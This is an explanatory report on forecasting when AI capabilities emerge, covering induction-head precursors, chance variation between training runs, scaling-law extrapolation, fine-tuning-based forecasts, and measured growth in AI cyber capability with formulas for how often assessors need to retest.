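Suppose each of those two steps takes 15 minutes by hand, a check takes 10 minutes, and the AI's time doesn't count. If the AI succeeds at a step with probability *a*, the data scientist needs an average of 1/*a* checks to get one good step. This saves time only if *a* is above 67%. If the AI does both steps before each 10-minute check, the average is 1/*a*² checks, which takes less time than the 30 minutes of manual work if *a* is above 58%. Until *a* reaches 58%, the data scientist has no reason to use the AI. Just above 58%,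 handing over both steps together saves time, although handing over either one alone would not.

Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of this in records of how people use AI at work. Steps done by AI tended to come next to each other, and the same kind of step was more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI did the neighbouring steps. They had a language model put each occupation's steps in order, so the result depends partly on whether that order is right. The argument also assumes that checking the work takes less effort than doing it, which may be false when a long analysis contains a subtle mistake.

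### Payoff thresholds

Even when every component improves steadily, the benefit may depend on reaching a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that gradually get better until one can reach the next island. If that island is 100 kilometres away, increasing a boat's range from 95 to 105 kilometres can open up trade with it. Someone who measured only trade would see no progress until the first boat arrived.

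AI Impacts replies that people invest more when they expect a large reward, and that the extra cost cancels much of the jump in value for money. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, and existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Buyers get a far better weapon at a far higher price, so value for money hardly changes even though bullet speed has jumped. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, because explosive power per kilogram jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump with it. AI Impacts says this reply is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

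The reply works only if developers know where the threshold is and can cross it by spending more. That is plausible for a designed capability, and it resembles Christiano's argument that developers will pay for a valuable ability early. It is much less plausible for a by-product capability, since nobody invests in reaching a threshold they haven't noticed. The reply also concerns value for money, while an assessor of a dangerous capability often needs to know whether it exists, because even a very expensive capability can do harm. However, if expensive versions come first, an assessor can get some warning by testing models with much larger budgets than ordinary users can afford.

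Chess is a popular example of a sudden payoff from steady progress. In one version, engines gained about 50 Elo points a year for forty years, and grandmasters went from winning 90% of games against computers in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later. The Elo system rates players so that someone with a lead of *d* points has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of about 382 points. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 763 points, which is 15 years at 50 points a year, not 10. Ten years at that rate would raise an engine's expected score from 10% to only about 66%. Either engines were improving faster than 50 points a year or the change took longer.

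Fifteen years out of forty is not very sudden, but how sudden the change looks depends on what people measure. In a 25-game match without draws, an engine's chance of winning the match rises from 10% to 90% with a gain of only about 180 points, or under four years of progress. Human players also differ greatly in strength, so engines beat amateurs long before they beat grandmasters. AI Impacts argues that AI in general has no single threshold for competing with humans, because people's skills vary so much.

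### Two cases in which better parts did not carry through

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks, some with access to language models and the others with only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the full sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate included no benefit.

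If a 1.4-fold gain were real and applied equally to three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. The trial showed no sign of such a rise, but with 153 participants it could easily have missed a smaller one. The two percentages represent about four people and five. The result is a good reason not to infer success at the whole task from modest gains in its parts, but it is weak evidence that AI gave no help. It is also a poor guide to current models, which are much stronger than those of mid-2025.

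The other case comes from commercial software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

Weak links could explain why releases grew less than coding activity. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30% when coding was originally about 36% of the work. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%, and further gains would have to come from testing, reviewing and deciding what to build. This is only an illustration, since the 2.8 figure uses the top of the range, a 180% increase in coding activity, and more activity may not mean more useful code. Downloads may have a different limit,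 because people don't have more time to try new programs when developers release more of them.

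## Forecasting arrival within a training run

A developer can measure a model's components many times during training. If one component reliably appears before the target capability, the developer might be able to use it to predict when the capability will arrive in that run. Researchers have tested this idea on a small capability, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This case is the best understood because they know which parts of the model produce the ability.

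### How the induction circuit works

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer processes text in layers, and for every token it keeps a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The layers contain *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The full set of weights is the head's *attention pattern*.

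An *induction head* helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced how these heads form during training, after discovering them in two-layer models for an earlier paper. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* gives most of its weight to the token just before the current one. At "Dursley", it adds a record that the token before was "Mrs".
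2. In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with these records. It finds a match at "Dursley" and gives that position most of its weight.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

Induction heads can repeat any pair of tokens from earlier in a text, even random ones that never occurred together in training. This can also make some predictions worse. While induction heads were forming, one model got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

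The previous-token head is the precursor to the induction head. On its own, it only records which token came before. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) write in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that presumably neither head reduces the model's error by itself.

Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never formed induction heads, as we would expect if the circuit needs two layers. They then supplied the precursor by changing the architecture so that any head could mix in information about the previous token. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and deeper models improved sooner.

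In ordinary models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 1–2% of training for large models. The models' general ability to use earlier text rose sharply in the same period. Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads produce most of that ability. Their evidence is causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones, where other circuits may form at the same time.

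### Why the circuit appears abruptly

To find the cause of the jump, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the circuit in their finished state from the first training step and watched the rest develop. Their two-layer models had to label an image by finding a matching image earlier in the sequence. When they supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern, a similarly shaped jump remained. When they also supplied the copying of the previous token's information, the jump shortened from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When they supplied everything except the final copying to the output, the model learned smoothly. They concluded that recording the previous token, matching, and copying to the output interact.

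A simplified version of their mathematical model explains why this produces a jump. Suppose the circuit's strength is the product of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, the correct product is 1, and the error is

½(1 − *abc*)²

Training then changes *a* at a rate proportional to *bc*(1 − *abc*). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this expression is about 0.01. If *a* is 0.1 but *b* and *c* are already 1, it is 0.9, so *a* changes about ninety times as fast. Each part therefore improves very slowly while the others are weak, and then they all speed up together.

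Forecasting from one precursor is difficult because the precursor may be ready while the circuit still lacks another part. Singh and colleagues found that matching took longer to learn when they used more kinds of image, and copying took longer when they used more labels. The time between the precursor and the capability may therefore change with the training data.

### Forecasting each run from its precursor

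One way to forecast the arrival of induction heads needs no precursor. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, estimate the number of training steps as

*U* = 574,000 ÷ (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

where *B* is the number of text sequences the model sees at each step and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, induction heads should form after about 2,800 steps. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. However, the equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't show which runs will be early or late.

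Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict those differences. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings except for the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters. Howe counted the precursor as present once an early head's average weight on the previous token reached 0.10, and the capability as present once the model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 units of log probability (a factor of about 7 in probability) at two checks in a row.

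The capability arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The rank correlation between the precursor's time and the capability's time was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the runs came in the same order on both. Lead times ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps, with a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to arrival.

A rule based on the model's training error ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and its worst alarm came 25 steps after the capability arrived. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone and concedes that this was a mistake, because a rule can rank runs perfectly even if it only detects the capability as it arrives.

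Howe also put an interval around each forecast, which was the precursor's time plus 975 steps. Howe used the errors on the first 15 runs to choose a width that should contain about 90% of future arrivals. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained all 15 arrivals in the remaining runs. This is encouraging, but intervals that contain only 82% of arrivals in the long run would still contain all 15 about one time in twenty. The runs were also fairly similar, so someone who knew the range of arrival times could have guessed step 6,525 for every run and never missed by more than 13%. Using the precursor reduced the likely error to about 2%.

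For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule and recorded it publicly before training new models with different settings. The last test in this table used a revised rule.

| Test | What changed | Arrivals inside the interval | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining original runs | Only the random seed | 15 of 15 | about 975 steps |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps |
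| Second blind test | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | about 988 steps |
| Third blind test (revised rule) | A new learning rate | 5 of 5 | not stated |

The revision was necessary because the 975-step gap turned out to depend on the speed of training. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, made the gap 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of sequences per step made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the precursor typically appeared about 84% of the way to the capability's arrival, so that

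arrival time ≈ 1.19 × precursor time

If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the capability should arrive at about step 5,950 under the revised rule, which gives 950 steps of warning. The original rule gives nearly the same forecast, step 5,975. If slower training delays the precursor until step 10,000, the forecast is step 11,900 under the revised rule and step 10,975 under the original.

The revised rule has a much wider interval, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's time. For a precursor at step 5,000, the interval is step 5,550 to step 6,800. The third blind test was fairly easy to pass because the interval was wide enough to include all 80 earlier runs. The five new arrivals came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the precursor's time, and their closeness to the forecast of 1.19 is better evidence for the rule.

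Howe's work is a single-author preprint about one capability in small models. Howe recorded the plans publicly in a personal code repository, not with an outside registry, and can't yet explain why the precursor appears when about 84% of the time to the capability's arrival has passed. Other researchers should repeat the experiments before anybody relies on that figure.

### Runs that cannot develop the capability

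All 30 of the original runs gained the capability, so no alarm in them could be false. Even a useless rule that gave an alarm at the first step of every run would have caught every arrival, with the longest possible lead time. Showing that such a rule is useless requires runs in which the capability would never arrive, even with more training. If a run merely ended before the capability arrived, its alarm could still have been right.

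Howe therefore trained 15 models that could not develop induction. Ten learned a version of the language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer. The precursor rule raised no alarm for any of them. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but in this language the current token alone was enough to predict the next one, so a model gained nothing by looking further back.

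The rule's most instructive failure came in a second language, which Howe designed to defeat it. Here the next token also depended on the previous one, so the previous-token head was useful on its own, just as the stalked barnacle's folds of skin hold its eggs whether or not its descendants ever have gills. In ten runs that could not develop induction, the head still appeared every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. All ten alarms were false because the head had formed for another purpose.

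Requiring a second signal removed the false alarms in the ten blocked runs. The revised alarm went off only when the previous-token head and a partial improvement in predicting repeated text were both present at the same check. In ten other runs that did gain the capability, it predicted the order of their arrival times exactly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. The second signal alone was not enough, because it briefly gave a false alarm in two of those ten runs and had not predicted timing in the first language.

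The combined signal gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked runs in the study, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, ten of which gain a capability, and the signal detects all ten. At a 9% false-alarm rate, it would also give about eight false alarms among the other 90, so only a little over half of its alarms would be correct.

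An assessor has to judge lead time, false-alarm rate and interval coverage together, because a bad forecaster can do well on any one of them. It can get long lead times by raising the alarm immediately, avoid false alarms by never raising one, and achieve perfect coverage with an interval as long as the whole run. The assessor should also check how many arrivals the forecaster missed and how wide its intervals were.

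Reducing false alarms can make a forecaster less reliable when the training changes. Howe found this in 466 runs of an older kind of experiment, in which a small model memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them (*grokking*). A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. Its median warning fell to zero when Howe changed the training in a way that broke the usual link between the size of the parameters and learning the rule. The change disrupted the same signals that had suppressed false alarms. A simpler forecaster still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms when unsuccessful runs resembled successful ones.

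### The same settings with different results

Chance can affect whether a capability arrives, as well as when. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 models at each size that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, so the choice of score had not created them.

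As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model at each size can easily mistake the gradual rise for a sudden threshold. If the chance of success rises through 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% over four sizes, one run at each size will produce two failures followed by two successes about 23% of the time. There was also a real threshold, because models below a minimum size never succeeded, but that size was well below the one at which most models did.

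Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random parameters 80 times, then continued training on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero, while others did at least as well as guessing. Much of the difference was whether they had learned to answer in the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format consistently from the same data. Randomizing the last layers of a trained model is only a substitute for training separate models from the beginning, which would have been too expensive.

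These experiments compared models at the end of training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also examined when an ability appeared during training. They used Pythia, a family of public models with saved copies, or *checkpoints*, from throughout training. They tested ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Models of the same size learned this at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models learned sooner on average.

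Differences in timing do not count against Howe's method, because the precursor is supposed to predict them. Models that never learn the capability are a harder problem. All 30 of Howe's original runs succeeded, and the blocked runs failed because Howe had made success impossible, so neither group shows whether the precursor can distinguish a run that will succeed from an identical run that will fail by chance. If the precursor forms in both, it will give false alarms even if it has no second use. If it forms only in the successful runs, it is more useful than Howe has shown. The best test would be a large set of identical runs in which about half gain the capability.

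Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart for such a test of induction. Howe found that the precursor was already strong at step 512 (about 1 billion tokens), when the models still had almost no induction, and that induction was present at the next checkpoint, step 1,000. The precursor also came first in two other model families, but their checkpoints were also too far apart to measure the lead time accurately.

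### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues also tested what a model was missing just before it gained an ability. They took the first checkpoint that answered a prompt correctly and the one immediately before it, and then worked in four steps:

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
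3. They ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct answer.
4. They replaced the patterns of the 16 highest-ranked heads at the same time.

Making the earlier model's heads read from the right tokens recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could already use the information in those tokens, although its answers had shown little sign of this. In the repetition task, both a previous-token head and a copying head needed the right attention pattern.

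Singh and colleagues found that supplying a perfect previous-token pattern did not remove the jump, but they supplied this one component at the start of training, before the rest of the circuit had formed. Baherwani and colleagues supplied up to 16 patterns near the end of the process, when the other components were already in place. These differences may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

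An assessor can't use this method to forecast a new capability, because the patterns have to come from a later checkpoint that already has it. The experiments also went back only one checkpoint and used simple prompts on models with fewer than a billion parameters. The ability appeared at different times for different prompts on the same task, so a forecaster has to decide in advance whether "arrival" means success on one prompt or on most of them.

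Baherwani and colleagues also trained a model on a separate task where they knew the correct attention pattern beforehand, and pushed the model towards that pattern throughout training. On the longest sequences, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps without this help but learned almost at once with it. A developer who found a similar shortcut for a more important capability could remove most of the lead time expected from earlier runs. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that a better training method could have this effect.

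### What a forecast for a frontier model would require

To forecast a capability's arrival in a frontier model from its precursor, researchers would first have to know what the precursor is. They found the precursor for induction by working out what each attention head did in small models. Howe points out that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor of this kind. An ability such as writing exploits probably draws on many circuits, and it may not be possible to reduce it to one or two measurements.

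The developer would also need to know how soon the capability follows the precursor. Even if the factor of 1.19 held for other capabilities, the warning could be very short. Suppose training takes 90 days and the capability arrives 2% of the way through, roughly when induction heads form in large models. The precursor would give about seven hours of warning. If the capability arrived on day 80, the warning would be over twelve days. The developer would have to measure the model often enough to detect the precursor within the shorter gap, or save checkpoints close enough together to find it later.

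False alarms are harder to measure because doing so requires models in which the capability is blocked, and a company normally trains only one model of its largest size and can't afford several more. Howe suggests blocking the capability by removing the training data it needs, which a developer could at least do with smaller models. For induction, researchers know roughly what to remove. When Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which a tenth of the tokens repeated an earlier one, induction heads formed if the next token also matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 10% or 20% of the time. Developers are much less likely to know which data produces a by-product capability.

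They would also need to know how often identical runs fail by chance, which they can't learn from a single run. Smaller models give some idea of this rate, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the chance of success changes with model size.

Finally, the forecast would have to still work after changes to the training method. Howe advises checking the rule again after any change that could affect how quickly capabilities appear. That includes most of the changes developers make between models. Developers may also switch from predicting text to rewarding completed tasks while training a single model. A capability that depends on a new harness may not arrive during training. A developer could begin with an ability that its smaller models already have, find a precursor to it in those models, and test the rule blind on the next larger model.

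## Forecasting the next models and deciding when to test again

Measuring a precursor during training helps only a developer who can see inside the model and knows what to look for. Most assessors have only the scores of existing models, but want to know whether the next model, or the one after it, will do something that no existing model can. Researchers have tried to predict this by extrapolating from many models, fine-tuning weak models, and scaling up the results of small experiments. The answer also affects how often assessors have to test, because the faster a capability grows, the less time there is between the warning and the capability's arrival.

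### Extrapolating from the scores of many models

Computing power alone is a poor basis for a forecast when the models come from different companies, because some developers get much more ability than others out of the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced it with a measure of general ability taken from ordinary benchmark scores. Fitting an *observational scaling law* takes four steps:

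1. Collect the scores of many public models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and so on.
2. Reduce each model's scores to three numbers with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most. Among 77 models, three numbers captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80%.
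3. Using only the weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the three numbers to success on the harder task.
4. Use the curve to predict how well a stronger model will do.

In most of their fits, the curve had the form

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂ + *b*₃*s*₃))

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the model's three numbers and the fit supplies the other values.

Ruan and colleagues normally fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, and tested the curves on 30 models above that limit. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the limit to a quarter of its usual level, because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores. The curves predicted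 fairly accurately where stronger models would start to succeed, and did much better than curves based on computing power. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, and the forecasts held up.

They also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents from the results of weaker models. This is limited evidence that such predictions work, because they held out only the best tenth of the models, leaving one or two to predict on each test.

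The main difficulty in forecasting a partly developed capability is that some of the weaker models have to do slightly better than guessing. If every model scores zero, a curve that starts to rise just beyond the best model fits the data as well as one that rises much later. If the models have only a few successes, one more correct answer can change the forecast greatly. Suppose three models, evenly spaced in general ability, get 1, 2 and 4 questions right out of 100. A fitted curve reaches a 50% success rate about four and a half models later. If the first model had got 2 right instead of 1, it would be about nine models later. An assessor can reduce this problem by asking many more questions or by giving partial credit.

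*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the best models' benchmark scores from their release dates, because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used. The method first uses a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better, from its release date. It then uses an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that rating. In tests on past models, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when forecasting directly from the date. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead.

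"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with a simple harness, and 87% with the best available one. Agents were expected to reach 90% in March 2026 with the best harness and in January 2028 with the simple one, a difference of about two years of progress. The 95% interval for when agents would reach expert-level performance on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

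Pimpale and colleagues worried that their forecasts were too cautious, because they had ignored models trained to reason at length before answering. But their SWE-bench Verified forecast for the best harness was probably too high. Anthropic's published scores for its best models were only a little above 80% that January. The following month OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved everything correctly would therefore have scored about 84% at most, unless it had seen the expected solutions in training. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%. Forecasters should find out how many of a benchmark's questions are sound before extrapolating towards the top of it.

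In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves still hold for later models. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that 98% of models should fall below, given the computing power used to train them. They fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models beat the curve too often in the earliest comparison.

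An error of 2 percentage points is less reassuring for a safety assessor than for a developer planning a budget. If 4% of models exceed the curve instead of 2%, the assessor has twice as many surprises. Zhang and colleagues also compared periods only where the ranges of computing power overlapped, so their results show how well the curve holds over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

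A change in how developers train models can make even a short-term forecast wrong. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method in which judges compare models in pairs, and tests whether the results can predict the abilities of models half a year newer. In mathematics and science, the method failed to improve on a simple baseline in four of ten periods. One of these failures came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models were much better at mathematics than the judges' comparisons had implied. The method did consistently well in programming and cybersecurity, but those tests began only in late 2025, after reasoning models had already appeared.

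### Fine-tuning weak models to see how near an ability is

When every available model does no better than guessing, an assessor can give the models some practice and see how much they need. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than before, and that more practice examples moved the starting point further. They turned this into a forecast:

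1. Take saved checkpoints from a model's training, all of which fail at the task when simply prompted.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of data from the task.
3. For each amount of data, find the training error at which the score starts to rise above guessing.
4. Fit a curve to these starting points and extend it down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

The curve they used was

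*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *D* is the number of practice examples, *E* is the training error at which the ability appears, and the fit supplies *k*, α and *C*. At the low end of the curve, the model gets no fine-tuning, so *E* there is the forecast for an ordinary future model.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They then left out the better checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still have worked.

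| Benchmark | Subject | How far ahead, in training computing power |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General and professional knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a 4.3-fold increase would give about 19 months of warning, and a 1.9-fold increase about eight. Better training methods would shorten both periods.

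These leads are less secure than the table suggests. On GSM8K, a forecast from somewhat better checkpoints failed although one from weaker checkpoints had succeeded, so luck seems to have played a part. The researchers also counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true training error. In their trial on Llama 2, they predicted that the ability to solve a difficult set of programming problems would appear at a training error 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters. On that scale, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in size, which could remove most of the warning. Many of their forecasts were much closer than 0.1, but they could not check the one for Llama 2.

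Even so, this is the most useful of the three approaches for a capability that looks absent, because it can produce a signal where prompting gives only zeros. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold range with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached a thousandfold ahead on tasks where smaller models already had some success. Forecasts reach much less far when there is no success to extrapolate from. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives the method's range as fourfold.

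Like any fine-tuning, the method doesn't work without practice examples. Snell and colleagues also expect it to work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, which a week-long task requires. An assessor could fine-tune for each component separately, but would still have to forecast how well the components work together. Fine-tuning a model on a dangerous ability makes it better at that ability, so the assessor has to keep the resulting copies secure.

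### Scaling up small experiments

Developers can also train very small models, measure how their error falls as they grow, and extend the trend to a large one. The usual formula is

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the researchers fit the remaining values. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became.

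This works only if the small models are properly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. They trained each size with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best. With 4 combinations the trend was invisible, and with 16 it was still too noisy to estimate. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and an accurate forecast required 256 combinations.

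Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include a good combination about 28% of the time for the smallest model and 73% for the larger one. An experimenter who tries only a few combinations underestimates small models more than large ones, and so may exaggerate the gain from size.

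Forecasters must then turn the forecast of error into a forecast of ability, which is much harder. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier work that predicted a model's error on one collection of text from its error on another, extrapolating up to about twenty times the computing power. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results on task performance and found that only 39% closely followed a simple trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

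*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports more accurate forecasts from a neural network trained on the past progress of many models than from a formula chosen in advance. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But average error is a weak guide to how well the network forecasts the exceptional tasks on which an ability suddenly appears, which are the ones that worry assessors most.

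Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extend a trend too far. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models Ruan and colleagues used to check their forecasts, is about 1,500 times the size of the largest model in Lourie, Cho and colleagues' experiments. Small experiments are more reliable for choosing between two designs than for predicting whether a frontier model will be able to write exploits.

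### The record on real systems

AISI regularly estimates how quickly AI's cyber ability is growing. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and tracks the length that the best models complete 80% of the time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied.

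Shortening the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 raises the projected growth in task length over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) quotes AISI as saying it was unclear whether the newest models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. AISI's tests couldn't show which, because the two models completed nearly all of the longest tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, so a model that can handle 15-hour tasks and one that can handle 50-hour tasks would get similar results on these tests.

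AISI presented these figures as measurements of past growth and said that they did not show how the rate would change. An assessor who had used either as a forecast would have expected capabilities to grow more slowly than they did.

Estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested tasks with ten security professionals. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. If growth is speeding up, the estimate from the longer period is steadier but describes a rate that no longer applies, and the more recent estimate is based on very few models. METR's figure for software tasks, about 4.2 months since late 2024, is close to AISI's second estimate. Since all three groups measure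 task length in similar ways, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used different methods.

AISI published the newest result on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, so an assessor who counted only finished attacks would have seen no sign in its results that a later model would succeed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI had consulted about its harder ranges, published a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

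Human forecasters also seem to have expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record of prediction), said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute's longer forecasts can't be scored yet. In the survey it published in June, the median expert expected AGI around 2050 and the median superforecaster around 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Underestimating benchmark progress doesn't prove those dates wrong, because the institute's definition of AGI requires outperforming strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and many of the components this needs may not appear in any benchmark.

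### The longest safe gap between tests

A doubling time is useful for deciding how often to test. Suppose a precursor appears the day after a test. The assessor finds it only at the next test, *G* months later, and then needs *A* months to confirm the result and put safeguards in place. If the target capability is *n* doublings beyond the precursor and each doubling takes *T* months, it arrives *nT* months after the precursor. The safeguards are ready in time only if *G* + *A* is no more than *nT*, so the longest safe gap is

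*G* = *nT* − *A*

If the target is two doublings beyond the precursor and acting takes five months, a doubling time of 8 months allows 2 × 8 − 5 = 11 months between tests. A doubling time of 4.7 months allows only 4.4 months. The doubling time is about 40% shorter, but the gap between tests is 60% shorter because acting still takes five months.

| Doubling time | Gap if one doubling apart | Two doublings apart | Three doublings apart |
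|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 3 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 0.7 months | 6.4 months | 12.1 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | none | 4.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 4.2 months (METR, software tasks) | none | 3.4 months | 7.6 months |

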